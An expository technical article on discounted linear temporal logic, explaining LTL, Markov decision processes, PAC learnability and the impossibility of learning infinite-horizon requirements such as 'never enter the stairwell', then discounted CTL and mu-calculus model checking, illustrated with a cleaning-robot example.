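# Discounted linear temporal logic as a learnable substitute for infinite-horizon requirements

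## Temporal logic, decision processes and what it means to learn a requirement

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time, such as "never enter an unsafe state" or "eventually reach the goal". Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 to verify programs. Its formulas describe behaviour that never ends, which suits systems with no natural last step, such as operating systems, traffic controllers and robots. Discounted LTL is a family of variants that keep the notation but give later events less weight.

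Much of the recent interest in these variants comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by trying actions in an environment whose workings it does not know. Designers usually specify the task through a reward, a number the agent receives at every step. Alur, Bastani and colleagues note in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) that good rewards are hard to design and that a poorly specified one can produce unwanted behaviour. A logical formula is often shorter and easier to check. Yang, Littman and Carbin give three examples from classic control in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). In LTL, keeping a pole upright is G up, getting a car to a goal is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up.

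### Runs, propositions and four operators

At every step, a robot cleaning an office building is in some state, and each state has labels that record which propositions are true there. A proposition is a statement about a state. For example, "stairwell" is true when the robot is in the stairwell, and "charger" is true when it is at its charger. An infinite run is the endless sequence of the robot's states and actions. An LTL formula is either true or false of the whole run.

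Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators.

| Formula | True of a run when | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step | X corridor: one step from now the robot is in the corridor |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F charger: sooner or later the robot reaches the charger |
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬stairwell: the robot never enters the stairwell |
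| p U q ("until") | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | slow U charger: the robot moves slowly until it reaches the charger |

Two of the four operators would be enough, because F and G can be defined using U. F q is shorthand for "true U q", and G p is shorthand for ¬F ¬p, since "always p" means that "not p" never happens. The "until" operator is stricter than the everyday word because it requires q to hold eventually. A robot that moves slowly forever without reaching the charger violates "slow U charger".

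The operators also nest. G F charger means that the robot keeps returning to the charger forever, while F G charger means that it eventually stays there forever. The robot's full requirement, to stay out of the stairwell and reach the charger, is G ¬stairwell ∧ F charger.

### What a finite observation can settle

Suppose an engineer watches the robot for a thousand steps and it stays out of the stairwell. This doesn't establish that the run satisfies G ¬stairwell, because the robot may enter the stairwell at step 1,001. If it had entered at step 400, the run would have violated the requirement, whatever the robot did afterwards. The reverse holds for F charger, because one visit to the charger satisfies it but no finite number of steps without a visit can violate it.

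Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, use a three-valued verdict on the part of a run seen so far. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. For "always p", after n steps in which p holds, p could still fail at the next step or hold forever, so the verdict is undecided for every n.

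A formula is a safety formula if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps of the run. It is a guarantee formula (also called "co-safety") if every satisfaction can be detected after finitely many steps. The table follows the classification in Bollig's (2026) lecture notes, in *Runtime Verification*.

| Formula | Every violation shows in finite time (safety) | Every satisfaction shows in finite time (guarantee) |
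|---|---|---|
| X p | yes | yes |
| G p | yes | no |
| F p | no | yes |
| p U q | no | yes |
| G F p | no | no |

The word "every" matters in the row for "until" because an observer can detect only some violations of "slow U charger", such as the robot speeding before it reaches the charger. The robot that crawls forever without reaching the charger also violates the formula, but an observer could never tell at any given moment.

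X p belongs to both classes, which makes it a finite-horizon formula. This means there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run decide whether the run satisfies the formula. Another example is ¬stairwell ∧ X ¬stairwell, which means "no stairwell now or at the next step". Yang and colleagues call these formulas finitary and note that they are exactly the overlap of safety and guarantee. If every run is decided at some finite step, and there are only finitely many possible labels, then a single H works for all runs.

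All this assumes that anything could come next. An observer who knows how the system behaves can confirm some "always" requirements in finite time. Bollig describes a system in which exactly one of two signals will ever occur, a harmless one or an error. Once the harmless signal arrives, the observer knows that no error will follow. In the same way, an engineer who knew that the charging dock locks the robot in place could confirm G ¬stairwell as soon as the robot docked. A learning agent starts without such knowledge. It has to estimate from experience how its environment behaves, and its estimates are never exact.

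### Decision processes and policies

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on earlier history. If the robot drives down a wet corridor past the stairwell, the transition function might assign probability 0.98 to reaching the far end of the corridor and 0.02 to ending up in the stairwell.

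A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the history so far, possibly at random. For discounted rewards, some optimal policy looks only at the current state, according to the survey by Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. An optimal policy for an LTL requirement may also need memory. A robot that must visit the charger first and the store room afterwards has to remember, when it stands in the corridor between them, whether it has charged yet, which takes one bit. A policy has finite memory if it needs only finitely many internal states, and for ordinary LTL in a finite MDP there is always an optimal policy of this kind.

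An MDP and a policy together determine the probability of every finite run, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the transition probability for each move. These probabilities determine the probability that the infinite run satisfies a given LTL formula, which is called the policy's satisfaction probability. If the robot goes through the wet corridor once, docks, and stays docked, its satisfaction probability for G ¬stairwell ∧ F charger is 0.98. If it instead patrols the corridor forever, it avoids the stairwell for n passes with probability 0.98^n. This is about 0.82 after ten passes but shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the satisfaction probability for G ¬stairwell is exactly 0.

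A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best value any policy can achieve. For example, if the best value is 0.98 and ε = 0.05, any policy with a value of at least 0.93 is ε-optimal.

### The PAC criterion

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. To collect a sample, it takes an action, observes the next state, and then either continues from there or resets to the initial state. After N samples it commits to a policy. Unlucky samples can mislead any algorithm, so we cannot require an algorithm to find a good policy with certainty. For example, a robot that tries the wet corridor a hundred times has a 13% chance of never slipping, and might well conclude that the corridor is dry.

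The standard demand is weaker, and its name is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks an accuracy ε and a tolerated probability of failure δ, and the algorithm must return an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Write π for the learned policy, V(π) for its value (its satisfaction probability, say, or its expected reward) and V_opt for the best achievable value. The criterion is then

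Pr[ V(π) ≥ V_opt − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, with N ≤ C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|).

The probability is over the random samples. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the same function C has to work for every MDP of that size. An objective is PAC learnable if some algorithm achieves this. Definitions differ in detail. In 2021, Yang, Littman and Carbin required C to be a polynomial, but they dropped this condition in a later paper. Alur and colleagues let the algorithm output a new policy at every step and bound the number of steps at which the policy is not ε-optimal.

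In all these versions, C may depend on the size of the MDP, on ε and on δ, but not on the transition probabilities. These are left out deliberately because, as *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) explains, an algorithm has access only to the arguments of C under the usual assumptions. It can therefore compute C, collect that many samples and stop, and the guarantee will hold. A bound that also depended on the smallest transition probability would be useless as a stopping rule, because evaluating it would require information that the samples are meant to provide.

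Guarantees of that conditional kind exist for LTL. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) lists several that depend on the minimal transition probability, the mixing time (how long the process takes to settle into its long-run behaviour) or similar parameters, and adds that these are typically unknown. Yang and colleagues proved that when such parameters are unknown, the PAC-learnable LTL formulas are exactly the finite-horizon ones, which rules out both G ¬stairwell and F charger.

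### Exponential discounting and the effective horizon

Ordinary reward objectives can also run forever, and yet they are PAC learnable when the rewards are discounted. Exponential discounting multiplies the reward at step t by λ^t, where the discount factor λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. (Most of the reinforcement-learning literature writes γ.) The value of a policy is the expected total

V(π) = E[ r₀ + λ r₁ + λ² r₂ + λ³ r₃ + … ].

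Belomestny and colleagues give the common justification for discounting, that rewards in the distant future often matter less than immediate ones. The value of λ sets how quickly the weight on future rewards decreases.

| Discount factor | Weight at step 10 | Weight at step 100 | Weight at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.000027 | about 10^−46 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
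| λ = 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weight falls to roughly 0.37 after 1/(1 − λ) steps, so a discount factor of λ = 0.99 loosely corresponds to a horizon of about a hundred steps. Each extra nine in the factor, as in 0.999, makes the horizon about ten times longer.

The effective horizon makes the loose sense precise. All the weights together sum to 1/(1 − λ), and the weights from step n onwards sum to λ^n/(1 − λ). The share of the total that lies at step n or later is therefore λ^n. Set this equal to ε and solve for n:

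effective horizon = log ε / log λ, rounded up to a whole number.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that covers all but a fraction ε of the discount function's mass. For ε = 0.01, this is 44 steps at λ = 0.9, 459 at λ = 0.99 and 4,603 at λ = 0.999. Events after that many steps can change the result by at most 1% of the largest possible total.

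Discounting thus makes the infinite-horizon problem finite, up to a small error. Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the folklore intuition that discounted rewards are learnable because the objective "effectively terminates". A rare transition can still cause a failure at step 50,000, but the steps from then on carry hardly any weight. If the transition is likely to occur within the effective horizon, it is common enough for a learner to observe it in a reasonable number of samples.

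Explicit sample bounds bear this out. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, analyse about the simplest method imaginable: sample every action in every state equally often, estimate the transition probabilities by counting, and then act as if the estimates were exact. For rewards between 0 and 1 they show that the method needs at most on the order of

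|S||A| / ((1 − λ)³ ε²) × ( log(1/δ) + |S||A| ε )

samples, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε and 1/(1 − λ). No transition probability appears anywhere in the formula. The discount factor does, and patience is expensive: a move from λ = 0.9 to λ = 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − λ)³ by a thousand. Part of that increase is a matter of scale, since the largest possible total also grows tenfold. If ε grows in proportion, the leading factor 1/((1 − λ)³ ε²) rises only tenfold. Either way the bound goes to infinity as λ approaches 1, the point at which discounting disappears.

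### A score that fades

Discounted LTL applies the same discounting to logic. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1 for a formula, instead of true or false, and the score depends on when things happen. In the version that Alur and colleagues study, "always p" scores 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n. With λ = 0.99, a robot that enters the stairwell at step 10 scores about 0.10, while one that enters at step 1,000 scores 0.99996, almost the same as the score of 1 for a robot that never enters. The logic is learnable because late events barely affect the score, which is also the obvious reason to distrust it for a rule such as "never enter the stairwell".

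## A two-action example: why "always stay safe" cannot be learned from finitely many samples

An MDP with one safe state and two actions is enough to show that no algorithm can learn "always stay safe" from finitely many samples. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* to argue that learning agents need a less strict logic than LTL, and Alur and colleagues returned to it in 2023. In the cleaning robot's version, the safe state is a corridor beside the stairwell. The robot patrols the corridor forever, and on each pass it drives along either the left wall or the right wall. One side is safe, but the floor slopes on the other, where each pass tips the robot into the stairwell with probability h, the hazard. The requirement is G ¬stairwell.

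A robot that always keeps to the safe side has satisfaction probability 1. A robot that always keeps to the sloping side survives n passes with probability (1 − h)^n, which approaches 0 as n grows. Its satisfaction probability is therefore 0, like that of the robot that patrols the wet corridor forever. A smaller positive h makes the fall take longer on average but doesn't change this probability.

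| Hazard per pass | Still safe after 1,000 passes | Still safe after 1 million passes | Average passes until the fall | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | never falls | 1 |
| 10^−9 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 1 billion | 0 |
| 10^−6 | 0.999 | 0.37 | 1 million | 0 |
| 10^−3 | 0.37 | practically 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The value is 1 when h is zero and 0 for every positive h. Littman and colleagues point out that every policy is therefore equally good if both sides have some positive hazard. A robot that falls once in a billion passes scores the same as one that falls every other pass. Few real machines have a hazard of exactly zero, so this failure to distinguish between policies is arguably as serious in practice as the learning problem.

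### A tiny error reverses the answer

Now suppose the robot doesn't know which side slopes. In one building the left side is safe and the right side has hazard h, and in the other the sides are reversed. If the robot's model has the two sides swapped, each estimated probability is wrong by only h, perhaps one in a billion. Yet the policy that is perfect in the model fails with certainty in the real building.

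Mixing the two sides doesn't help. Let L and R be the numbers of left and right passes that the policy would make if the robot never fell. The robot survives with probability (1 − h)^R in the building where the left side is safe, and with probability (1 − h)^L in the building where the right side is safe. The patrol never ends, so L or R is infinite, and at least one of these probabilities is 0. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to at most 1, even after averaging over any random choices it makes. The best achievable probability is 1 in each building, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is ε-optimal in both.

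The robot therefore has to find out which building it is in, and only a fall can reveal that. With h = 10^−6, a thousand trial passes on each side produce no fall 99.9% of the time, and the results are then identical in both buildings. More passes can rule out smaller hazards, but never all of them. A run of N clean passes has a probability above 5% for any hazard below about 3/N, so a million clean passes make only hazards above three in a million implausible. Yet any nonzero hazard, however small, gives a satisfaction probability of 0. For this reason, Littman and colleagues consider plain LTL too strict to rely on when an agent has to learn its environment.

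### The simulation lemma

Discounted rewards forgive small errors, and the result that makes this precise is the simulation lemma. It goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who used it to analyse exploration. Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and rewards, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and action the two lists of next-state probabilities differ by at most η, adding up the absolute differences. Then for every policy π,

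|V(π) − V′(π)| ≤ λη / (2(1 − λ)²),

where V and V′ are the policy's discounted values in the two MDPs.

The factor η/2 is the most probability that the wrong model can send to the wrong states in a single step. A run that goes to a wrong state loses at most its entire future reward, 1/(1 − λ), and the factor λ appears because that loss starts one step later. The other 1/(1 − λ) comes from the discounted sum over steps, since the same error can recur at every step.

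A learner can lose reward by planning in the wrong model and acting in the real one. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this loss is at most twice the error above, so it is at most ε if η ≤ ε(1 − λ)²/λ. With λ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100, and the learner can come within 1 of the best total if it knows the transition probabilities to within about 0.0001. This tolerance depends on ε and λ but not on the MDP, so the learner can work out in advance how many samples it needs. It may well miss a one-in-a-billion hazard, but this would barely reduce its total reward.

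Lobel and Parr also find the worst case, and it turns out to be the corridor again. In one MDP a state pays 1 at every step forever. In the other, the same state leaks with probability h per step into a state that pays nothing. As a share of the largest possible total, the difference in value is exactly

λh / (1 − λ + λh).

For any fixed λ below 1, this goes to 0 as h goes to 0, but for any fixed h above 0, it goes to 1 as λ goes to 1. Ordinary LTL corresponds to λ = 1, where even the smallest leak causes a total loss of value, so no version of the lemma can hold there.

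*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives a sharper form of the failure. It constructs an MDP and a safety requirement such that, for every δ > 0, some model matches all the true transition probabilities to within δ, but every policy that is optimal in the model has satisfaction probability 0 in the true MDP. For "always" requirements, the paper also proves that no translation into discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal reward means nearly optimal satisfaction. The proof covers translations that take at most one step in the original MDP for each step in the translated one, and the paper leaves open the case where that number is unbounded.

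### The mirrored pair

The lack of a simulation lemma doesn't prove that learning is impossible, because some algorithm might learn without estimating a model. Yang and colleagues rule this out by proving that an LTL formula is PAC learnable if and only if it is finite-horizon. Their lower bound applies even to learners that, unlike the robot, can place the system in any state and sample any action there.

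The proof starts with the formula F charger (eventually reach the charger) and two mirrored MDPs, described here as buildings. In each building, a robot starts in a lobby with two buttons. Pressing a button usually does nothing, but with probability p it moves the robot out of the lobby permanently. In building 1, button 1 leads to the charger and button 2 to a sealed basement. In building 2, the buttons are swapped. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button reaches the charger with probability 1, so the best achievable value is 1 in both buildings.

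Both buttons have the same chance p of moving the robot, so any policy leaves the lobby eventually. The time of departure and the last button pressed also follow the same distribution in both buildings. If the last press was on button 1, the robot reaches the charger in building 1 and the basement in building 2, and for button 2 the reverse is true. Every policy therefore satisfies

V₁(π) + V₂(π) = 1,

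and for ε < 1/2 it can be ε-optimal in at most one building.

Suppose an algorithm's samples contain no departure from the lobby. The two buildings differ only in where departures lead, so these samples are equally likely in both, and the algorithm chooses its policy in the same way. The probabilities that this policy is ε-optimal in building 1 and in building 2 then add up to at most 1, so in at least one building the probability is at most 1/2.

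With N samples, the probability of observing no departure is at least (1 − p)^N. In the less favourable building, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. The PAC criterion allows a failure probability of at most δ, which gives (1 − p)^N ≤ 2δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05 the bound is roughly 2.3/p.

| Departure probability p | Samples needed for δ = 0.05 |
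|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 22 |
| 0.01 | at least 230 |
| 10^−3 | at least 2,302 (about 2,300) |
| 10^−6 | at least 2,302,584 (about 2.3 million) |

The learner doesn't know which row applies, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every MDP with three states and two actions at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A million samples are too few for the lobby with p = 10^−6, and any larger number is too few for some smaller p. Relaxing ε or δ barely helps. The bound doesn't depend on ε as long as ε is below 1/2, and a learner that may fail a quarter of the time still needs about 0.69/p samples. The bound reaches zero only at δ = 1/2, which a coin toss achieves without any samples.

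Allowing more than polynomially many samples would not help either, because the argument does not use the polynomial condition in the 2021 definition. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues stress in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the impossibility holds even if the bound on samples is an arbitrary function of the inputs.

### From one formula to all of them

Yang and colleagues introduce "uncommittable" words to extend the bound to every other infinite-horizon formula. A word is an infinite sequence of labels, which are the parts of a run that a formula can refer to. A word is uncommittable if it eventually repeats a finite pattern forever, and if switching to one particular continuation would change whether it satisfies the formula, no matter how many repetitions came first.

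| Formula | Pattern repeated forever | Verdict | Detour that stays available | Verdict after the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬stairwell | in the corridor | true | enter the stairwell | false |
| F charger | away from the charger | false | visit the charger | true |
| slow U charger | slow and away from the charger | false | reach the charger | true |
| G F charger | at the charger | true | leave and never return | false |

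Given such a word, they rebuild the lobby so that the waiting states form a loop labeled with the repeated pattern. One exit leads to states that continue the pattern forever, and the other leads to states labeled with the detour. The good exit is the one that continues the pattern for G ¬stairwell and the one that leads to the detour for F charger. In both cases, a run satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the good exit. Every policy therefore has the same satisfaction probability as it had for F charger in the original lobby, and the same lower bound holds.

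It remains to show that every infinite-horizon formula has an uncommittable word. Any LTL formula has an equivalent finite automaton that reads the labels one at a time and accepts or rejects according to which states it visits infinitely often. If no accepting cycle had a path to a rejecting cycle, the formula would be certain to hold once a run reached an accepting cycle. Every satisfaction would then be detectable in finite time, so the formula would be a guarantee formula. The automaton of a formula that is not a guarantee formula must therefore have an accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels along the accepting cycle form the repeated pattern, and the labels along the path and around the rejecting cycle form the detour. The same argument with "accepting" and "rejecting" exchanged covers formulas that are not safety formulas. The finite-horizon formulas are exactly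 those that are both safety and guarantee formulas, so every infinite-horizon formula lacks at least one of these properties and has an uncommittable word.

The converse is easier to prove. If the first H steps decide a formula, one can attach its automaton to the MDP and pay a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. Maximising the expected reward over H steps then maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and PAC algorithms for that problem already exist. The one Yang and colleagues use needs on the order of H³/ε² + H⁴/ε samples, ignoring logarithms. The number of samples also depends on the size of the automaton, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. "Stay out of the stairwell for 1,000 steps" is therefore learnable, although "stay out of the stairwell" isn't. A hazard h causes a fall within H steps with probability at most hH, so a learner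 can safely ignore hazards well below ε/H.

### A parallel result for safety

While the paper by Yang, Littman and Carbin was under review, Alur and colleagues published a proof that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety requirements. Their proof also uses two MDPs. In each, one action has a tiny probability of leading to an unsafe state and the other has none, and the two actions swap roles between the MDPs. The algorithm outputs one policy per step, and their version of the PAC criterion requires that, with high probability, at most N of these policies are not ε-optimal.

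To refute such a guarantee, the proof uses the first 2N + 1 policies and a leak so small that, with probability at least 0.9, these steps reveal nothing. If the guarantee held, most of these policies would be good for one MDP with probability at least 0.8, and the same would be true for the other MDP. No policy is good for both, so these two events are mutually exclusive. Their probabilities can therefore sum to at most 1, but the guarantee would make the sum at least 1.6.

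This theorem is weaker in one respect. It shows that no algorithm can learn all safety requirements, and a single unlearnable formula is enough to prove that. Yang and colleagues prove the impossibility separately for each infinite-horizon formula, so they can say exactly which formulas are learnable. But the safety proof applies directly to "never enter the stairwell", without going through reachability. Alur and colleagues add that the theorem also rules out PAC learning for long-run average rewards, because average rewards can express safety requirements.

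### Fifteen algorithms in the lobby

A worst-case theorem does not establish how existing algorithms behave. Yang and colleagues tested fifteen algorithms, each pairing one of five published schemes for turning an LTL formula into rewards with one of three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). Their main environment corresponds to the lobby with the formula F charger. They used five values of p from 10^−1 to 10^−3 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 10^5. For each combination, they ran the algorithm repeatedly to estimate the probability that it returned an ε-optimal policy, with ε = 0.1.

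The paper shows one algorithm in detail, Q-learning with several discount factors. For each p, the probability of success rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increases. As p falls, the algorithm needs more samples to reach a success probability of 0.9, and the paper describes this growth as exponential. That fits the lower bound, because the paper lowers p by a constant factor each time, and even a requirement proportional to 1/p grows exponentially over such steps. For a success probability of 0.9, the bound is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 10^−3, so no algorithm could have avoided a roughly hundredfold increase.

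The other algorithms gave similar results, as did a second environment, a grid with trap cells where the robot's moves sometimes fail. The grid is weaker evidence about rare events because the probability of a failed move varied only from 0.9 to 0.6, and the lobby is the theorem's counterexample. Still, the experiment shows that the dependence on p affects published algorithms at moderate probabilities, not only in a contrived limit.

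### What remains possible

The theorem rules out a guarantee after a number of samples fixed in advance, but a learner can still find the right policy eventually. In the corridor, a simple learner alternates between the two sides until the robot falls, resets it, and chooses the other side from then on. With probability 1, this learner is right from some point onwards. If h = 10^−6, the fall takes a million passes on the sloping side on average. Until then, the learner's choice is a guess, and its record doesn't show how much longer it has to wait.

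In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges in this way for all of LTL. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Le and colleagues gave the first such algorithm in 2024. The 2026 paper adds a method that works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 2^−k and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that assumption. The assumption eventually becomes true, and with probability 1 all policies from some stage onwards are exactly optimal. That stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the user can't tell when the algorithm has reached it.

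The theorem also doesn't apply when an engineer has enough prior knowledge. If every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 10^−3, the case in the bottom row of the table of sample sizes can't occur. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that knowing which transitions are possible can also be enough. In the corridor, this would identify the side with hazard zero. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms often work well in practice despite the impossibility, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. This is plausible but not very reassuring for a safety requirement, where the main worry is a rare transition that nobody has yet observed.

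## Discounted logics for checking known systems, 2003 to 2014

Computer scientists began to discount temporal logic almost two decades before the impossibility results for learning, and for a different reason. They worked on model checking, in which an algorithm takes a mathematical model of a system and a formula and determines whether the system satisfies the formula. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argued in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that, for a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than a possible bug today. (The argument suits a web server better than a robot beside a stairwell.)

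A companion paper, *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (de Alfaro, 2003), adds a reason for discounting based on how long systems last. F charger is true even if the robot first reaches the charger long after its motors should have worn out. G ¬stairwell is false even if the robot first enters the stairwell after many times its expected life. The discounted versions score λ^k if the robot first reaches the charger after k steps, and 1 − λ^k if it first enters the stairwell after k steps. Two runs that agree before step k therefore have scores that differ by at most λ^k.

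### Values as solutions of an equation

The 2003 theory builds on the μ-calculus, a logic whose formulas define sets of states through equations. With numbers in place of sets, the equation for discounted F charger is

x(s) = max{ charger(s), λ · (best expected x one step later) },

where charger(s) is 1 if the robot is at the charger in state s and 0 otherwise. For discounted G ¬stairwell it is

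x(s) = min{ safe(s), (1 − λ) + λ · (best expected x one step later) },

where safe(s) is 1 outside the stairwell and 0 inside it. The extra term 1 − λ comes from negation. "Always safe" should score 1 minus the score of "eventually unsafe", and 1 − λ(1 − x) equals (1 − λ) + λx.

A solution of such an equation is called a fixpoint, and without discounting an equation may have many. For a robot locked in an empty closet, both equations reduce to x = x, which holds for every x, so a μ-calculus formula has to specify the least fixpoint, 0, for F charger and the greatest, 1, for G ¬stairwell. With λ below 1, the equations become x = λx and x = (1 − λ) + λx, whose unique solutions are 0 and 1 respectively.

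The same holds for larger systems. Applying the equation to two candidate solutions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most λ, so there can't be two different solutions. An algorithm can start from any guess between 0 and 1 and apply the equation repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most λ^n, so the algorithm can reach any precision. At λ = 0.99, bringing the error below 0.01 takes 459 rounds, which is also the effective horizon for ε = 0.01.

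On the sloping side of the corridor, where each pass has hazard h, the safety equation is x = (1 − λ) + λ(1 − h)x. Its solution is

x = (1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λh).

At λ = 0.99, this discounted value is about 0.9999 for a hazard of one in a million, 0.91 for one in a thousand and 0.09 for one in ten. Ordinary LTL gives all three a satisfaction probability of 0. The discounted value's shortfall from 1 equals the worst-case loss that Lobel and Parr found.

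The equations also work for games, if "best expected" takes the opponent's best reply into account. In one of de Alfaro's examples, two players each pick a bit at every step, and player 1 reaches the goal when the bits match. Random bits match half the time, so x = λ(1/2 + x/2), which gives x = λ/(2 − λ). As λ approaches 1, x also approaches 1, which is the probability that player 1 eventually reaches the goal.

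Discounted values also converge to the ordinary probabilities in this way for nested requirements, but with several discount factors the order of the limits matters. For example, an equation can use two factors, a and b. Away from the charger, the value is a times the value one step later. At the charger, it is 1 − b plus b times the value one step later. The value converges to the probability of G F charger (the robot keeps returning to the charger) if a goes to 1 first and b afterwards, and to the probability of F G charger (the robot eventually stays there) if b goes to 1 first.

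Now suppose the robot alternates forever between the charger and the corridor, which satisfies G F charger but not F G charger. If it starts at the charger, its value is (1 − b)/(1 − ab).

| a | b | Value of the alternating run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If both factors are equal, the value tends to 1/2 as they approach 1, which is the right answer for neither requirement.

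### Discounted CTL

Few engineers write specifications as fixpoint equations. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003), written by a group that included all three founders of the theory, applied discounting to a more readable language, computation tree logic (CTL). CTL uses the same temporal operators as LTL but pairs each with a quantifier. ∃F p is true in a state if some future from that state reaches p, and ∀F p is true if every future does.

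In discounted CTL, every formula has a value between 0 and 1 in each state. The basic labels can also be fractions, such as how full a tank is.

| Ordinary CTL | Discounted CTL |
|---|---|
| not φ | 1 − (value of φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values (min) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values (max) |
| F φ, along a path | the largest value of λ^i · φ(i) over all steps i |
| G φ, along a path | the smallest value of 1 − λ^i · (1 − φ(i)) over all steps i |
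| ∃ and ∀, in an MDP | the highest and lowest expected value that any policy achieves |

Here φ(i) is the value of φ in the state at step i. If φ is either true or false at each step and first fails at step n, G φ has the value 1 − λ^n along the path. Alur and colleagues used the same score twenty years later. The logic also adds an operator for the discounted average along a path, (1 − λ) · Σ λ^i φ(i).

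The table defines the path semantics, in which one scores each complete path and then takes the expected score. One could instead solve a fixpoint equation like those above. The two methods always agree for ordinary CTL but can differ for discounted CTL, as a three-state Markov chain (an MDP without choices) shows. The system starts in a state with level 0.2. It then moves to a state with level 1 or a state with level 0, each with probability 1/2, and stays there. The formula is ∃F level, with λ = 0.8.

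Under the path semantics, the path to level 1 scores 0.8, because it reaches that level one step late. The other path scores 0.2, the level of its first state. The expected score is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. The fixpoint equation instead gives 0.4, the larger of the current level, 0.2, and the discounted expectation one step later, 0.8 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

The fixpoint value is lower because it corresponds to someone who must decide whether to stop without seeing what comes next. De Alfaro and colleagues compare this to choosing when to retire if the bonus changes from day to day. The path value corresponds to an observer who only records the highest water level in a vessel. The disagreement requires both probabilities and fractional values, but not discounting, since with λ = 1 the values would still differ, at 0.6 and 0.5. If every label is 0 or 1, the first state with label 1 is also the best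 moment to stop, so the two semantics agree on formulas without nested quantifiers. With nesting, they can differ again because the inner formula produces fractions.

The path semantics also makes planning harder, because a good policy may need to remember the best level so far. Suppose there is no discounting and a policy can choose between a certain level of 0.8 and an even chance of 1 or 0. If the path has already reached 0.8, the gamble is better, since the expected maximum is 0.9. If the path has not risen above 0, the certain 0.8 is better than the gamble's expected 0.5. De Alfaro and colleagues handle this with linear programs that include the best level so far as a variable. For MDPs, the running time is polynomial in the size of the system but exponential in the length of the formula. For Markov chains and for systems without probabilities, it is polynomial in both.

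### Small errors in the model

The logic was designed to be robust to small modelling errors, which can reverse a verdict in ordinary temporal logic. To measure such errors, de Alfaro and colleagues define the distance between two MDPs with the same states as the largest difference between corresponding labels or between matching actions. The difference between two matching actions is the sum, over all next states, of the differences in their probabilities.

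The robustness theorem requires all discount factors to be below 1. Under the fixpoint semantics, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if two MDPs are within distance δ, the values of every formula in every state differ by at most ε. Under the path semantics, there is such a δ for each maximum nesting depth of the formulas, but no single δ works for all depths.

A robot on a slippery landing shows what goes wrong. With probability h it slides into the stairwell and stays there, and otherwise it docks safely forever. Nest the operator ∃F n times in front of "stairwell", and let x_n be the value on the landing under the path semantics. In ordinary logic the repetition adds nothing, since "eventually eventually p" is just "eventually p". Here, a robot that docks still has the inner formula's value from its first state, and one that slides scores λ. This gives

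x_(n+1) = (1 − h) · x_n + h · λ, starting from x_0 = 0.

For h = 0.01 and λ = 0.99, the value is about 0.01 at depth 1, 0.09 at depth 10 and 0.63 at depth 100, and it approaches λ as depth increases. If h is 0, the value is 0 at every depth. So however small a positive h is, a deep enough formula has a value near λ in one model and 0 in the other. De Alfaro and colleagues calculate the example with a factor of 1, where the limit is 1, but a factor below 1 doesn't remove the gap. Under the fixpoint semantics, the value is λh at every depth. Engineers seldom nest more than a few operators, so the condition is mild in practice.

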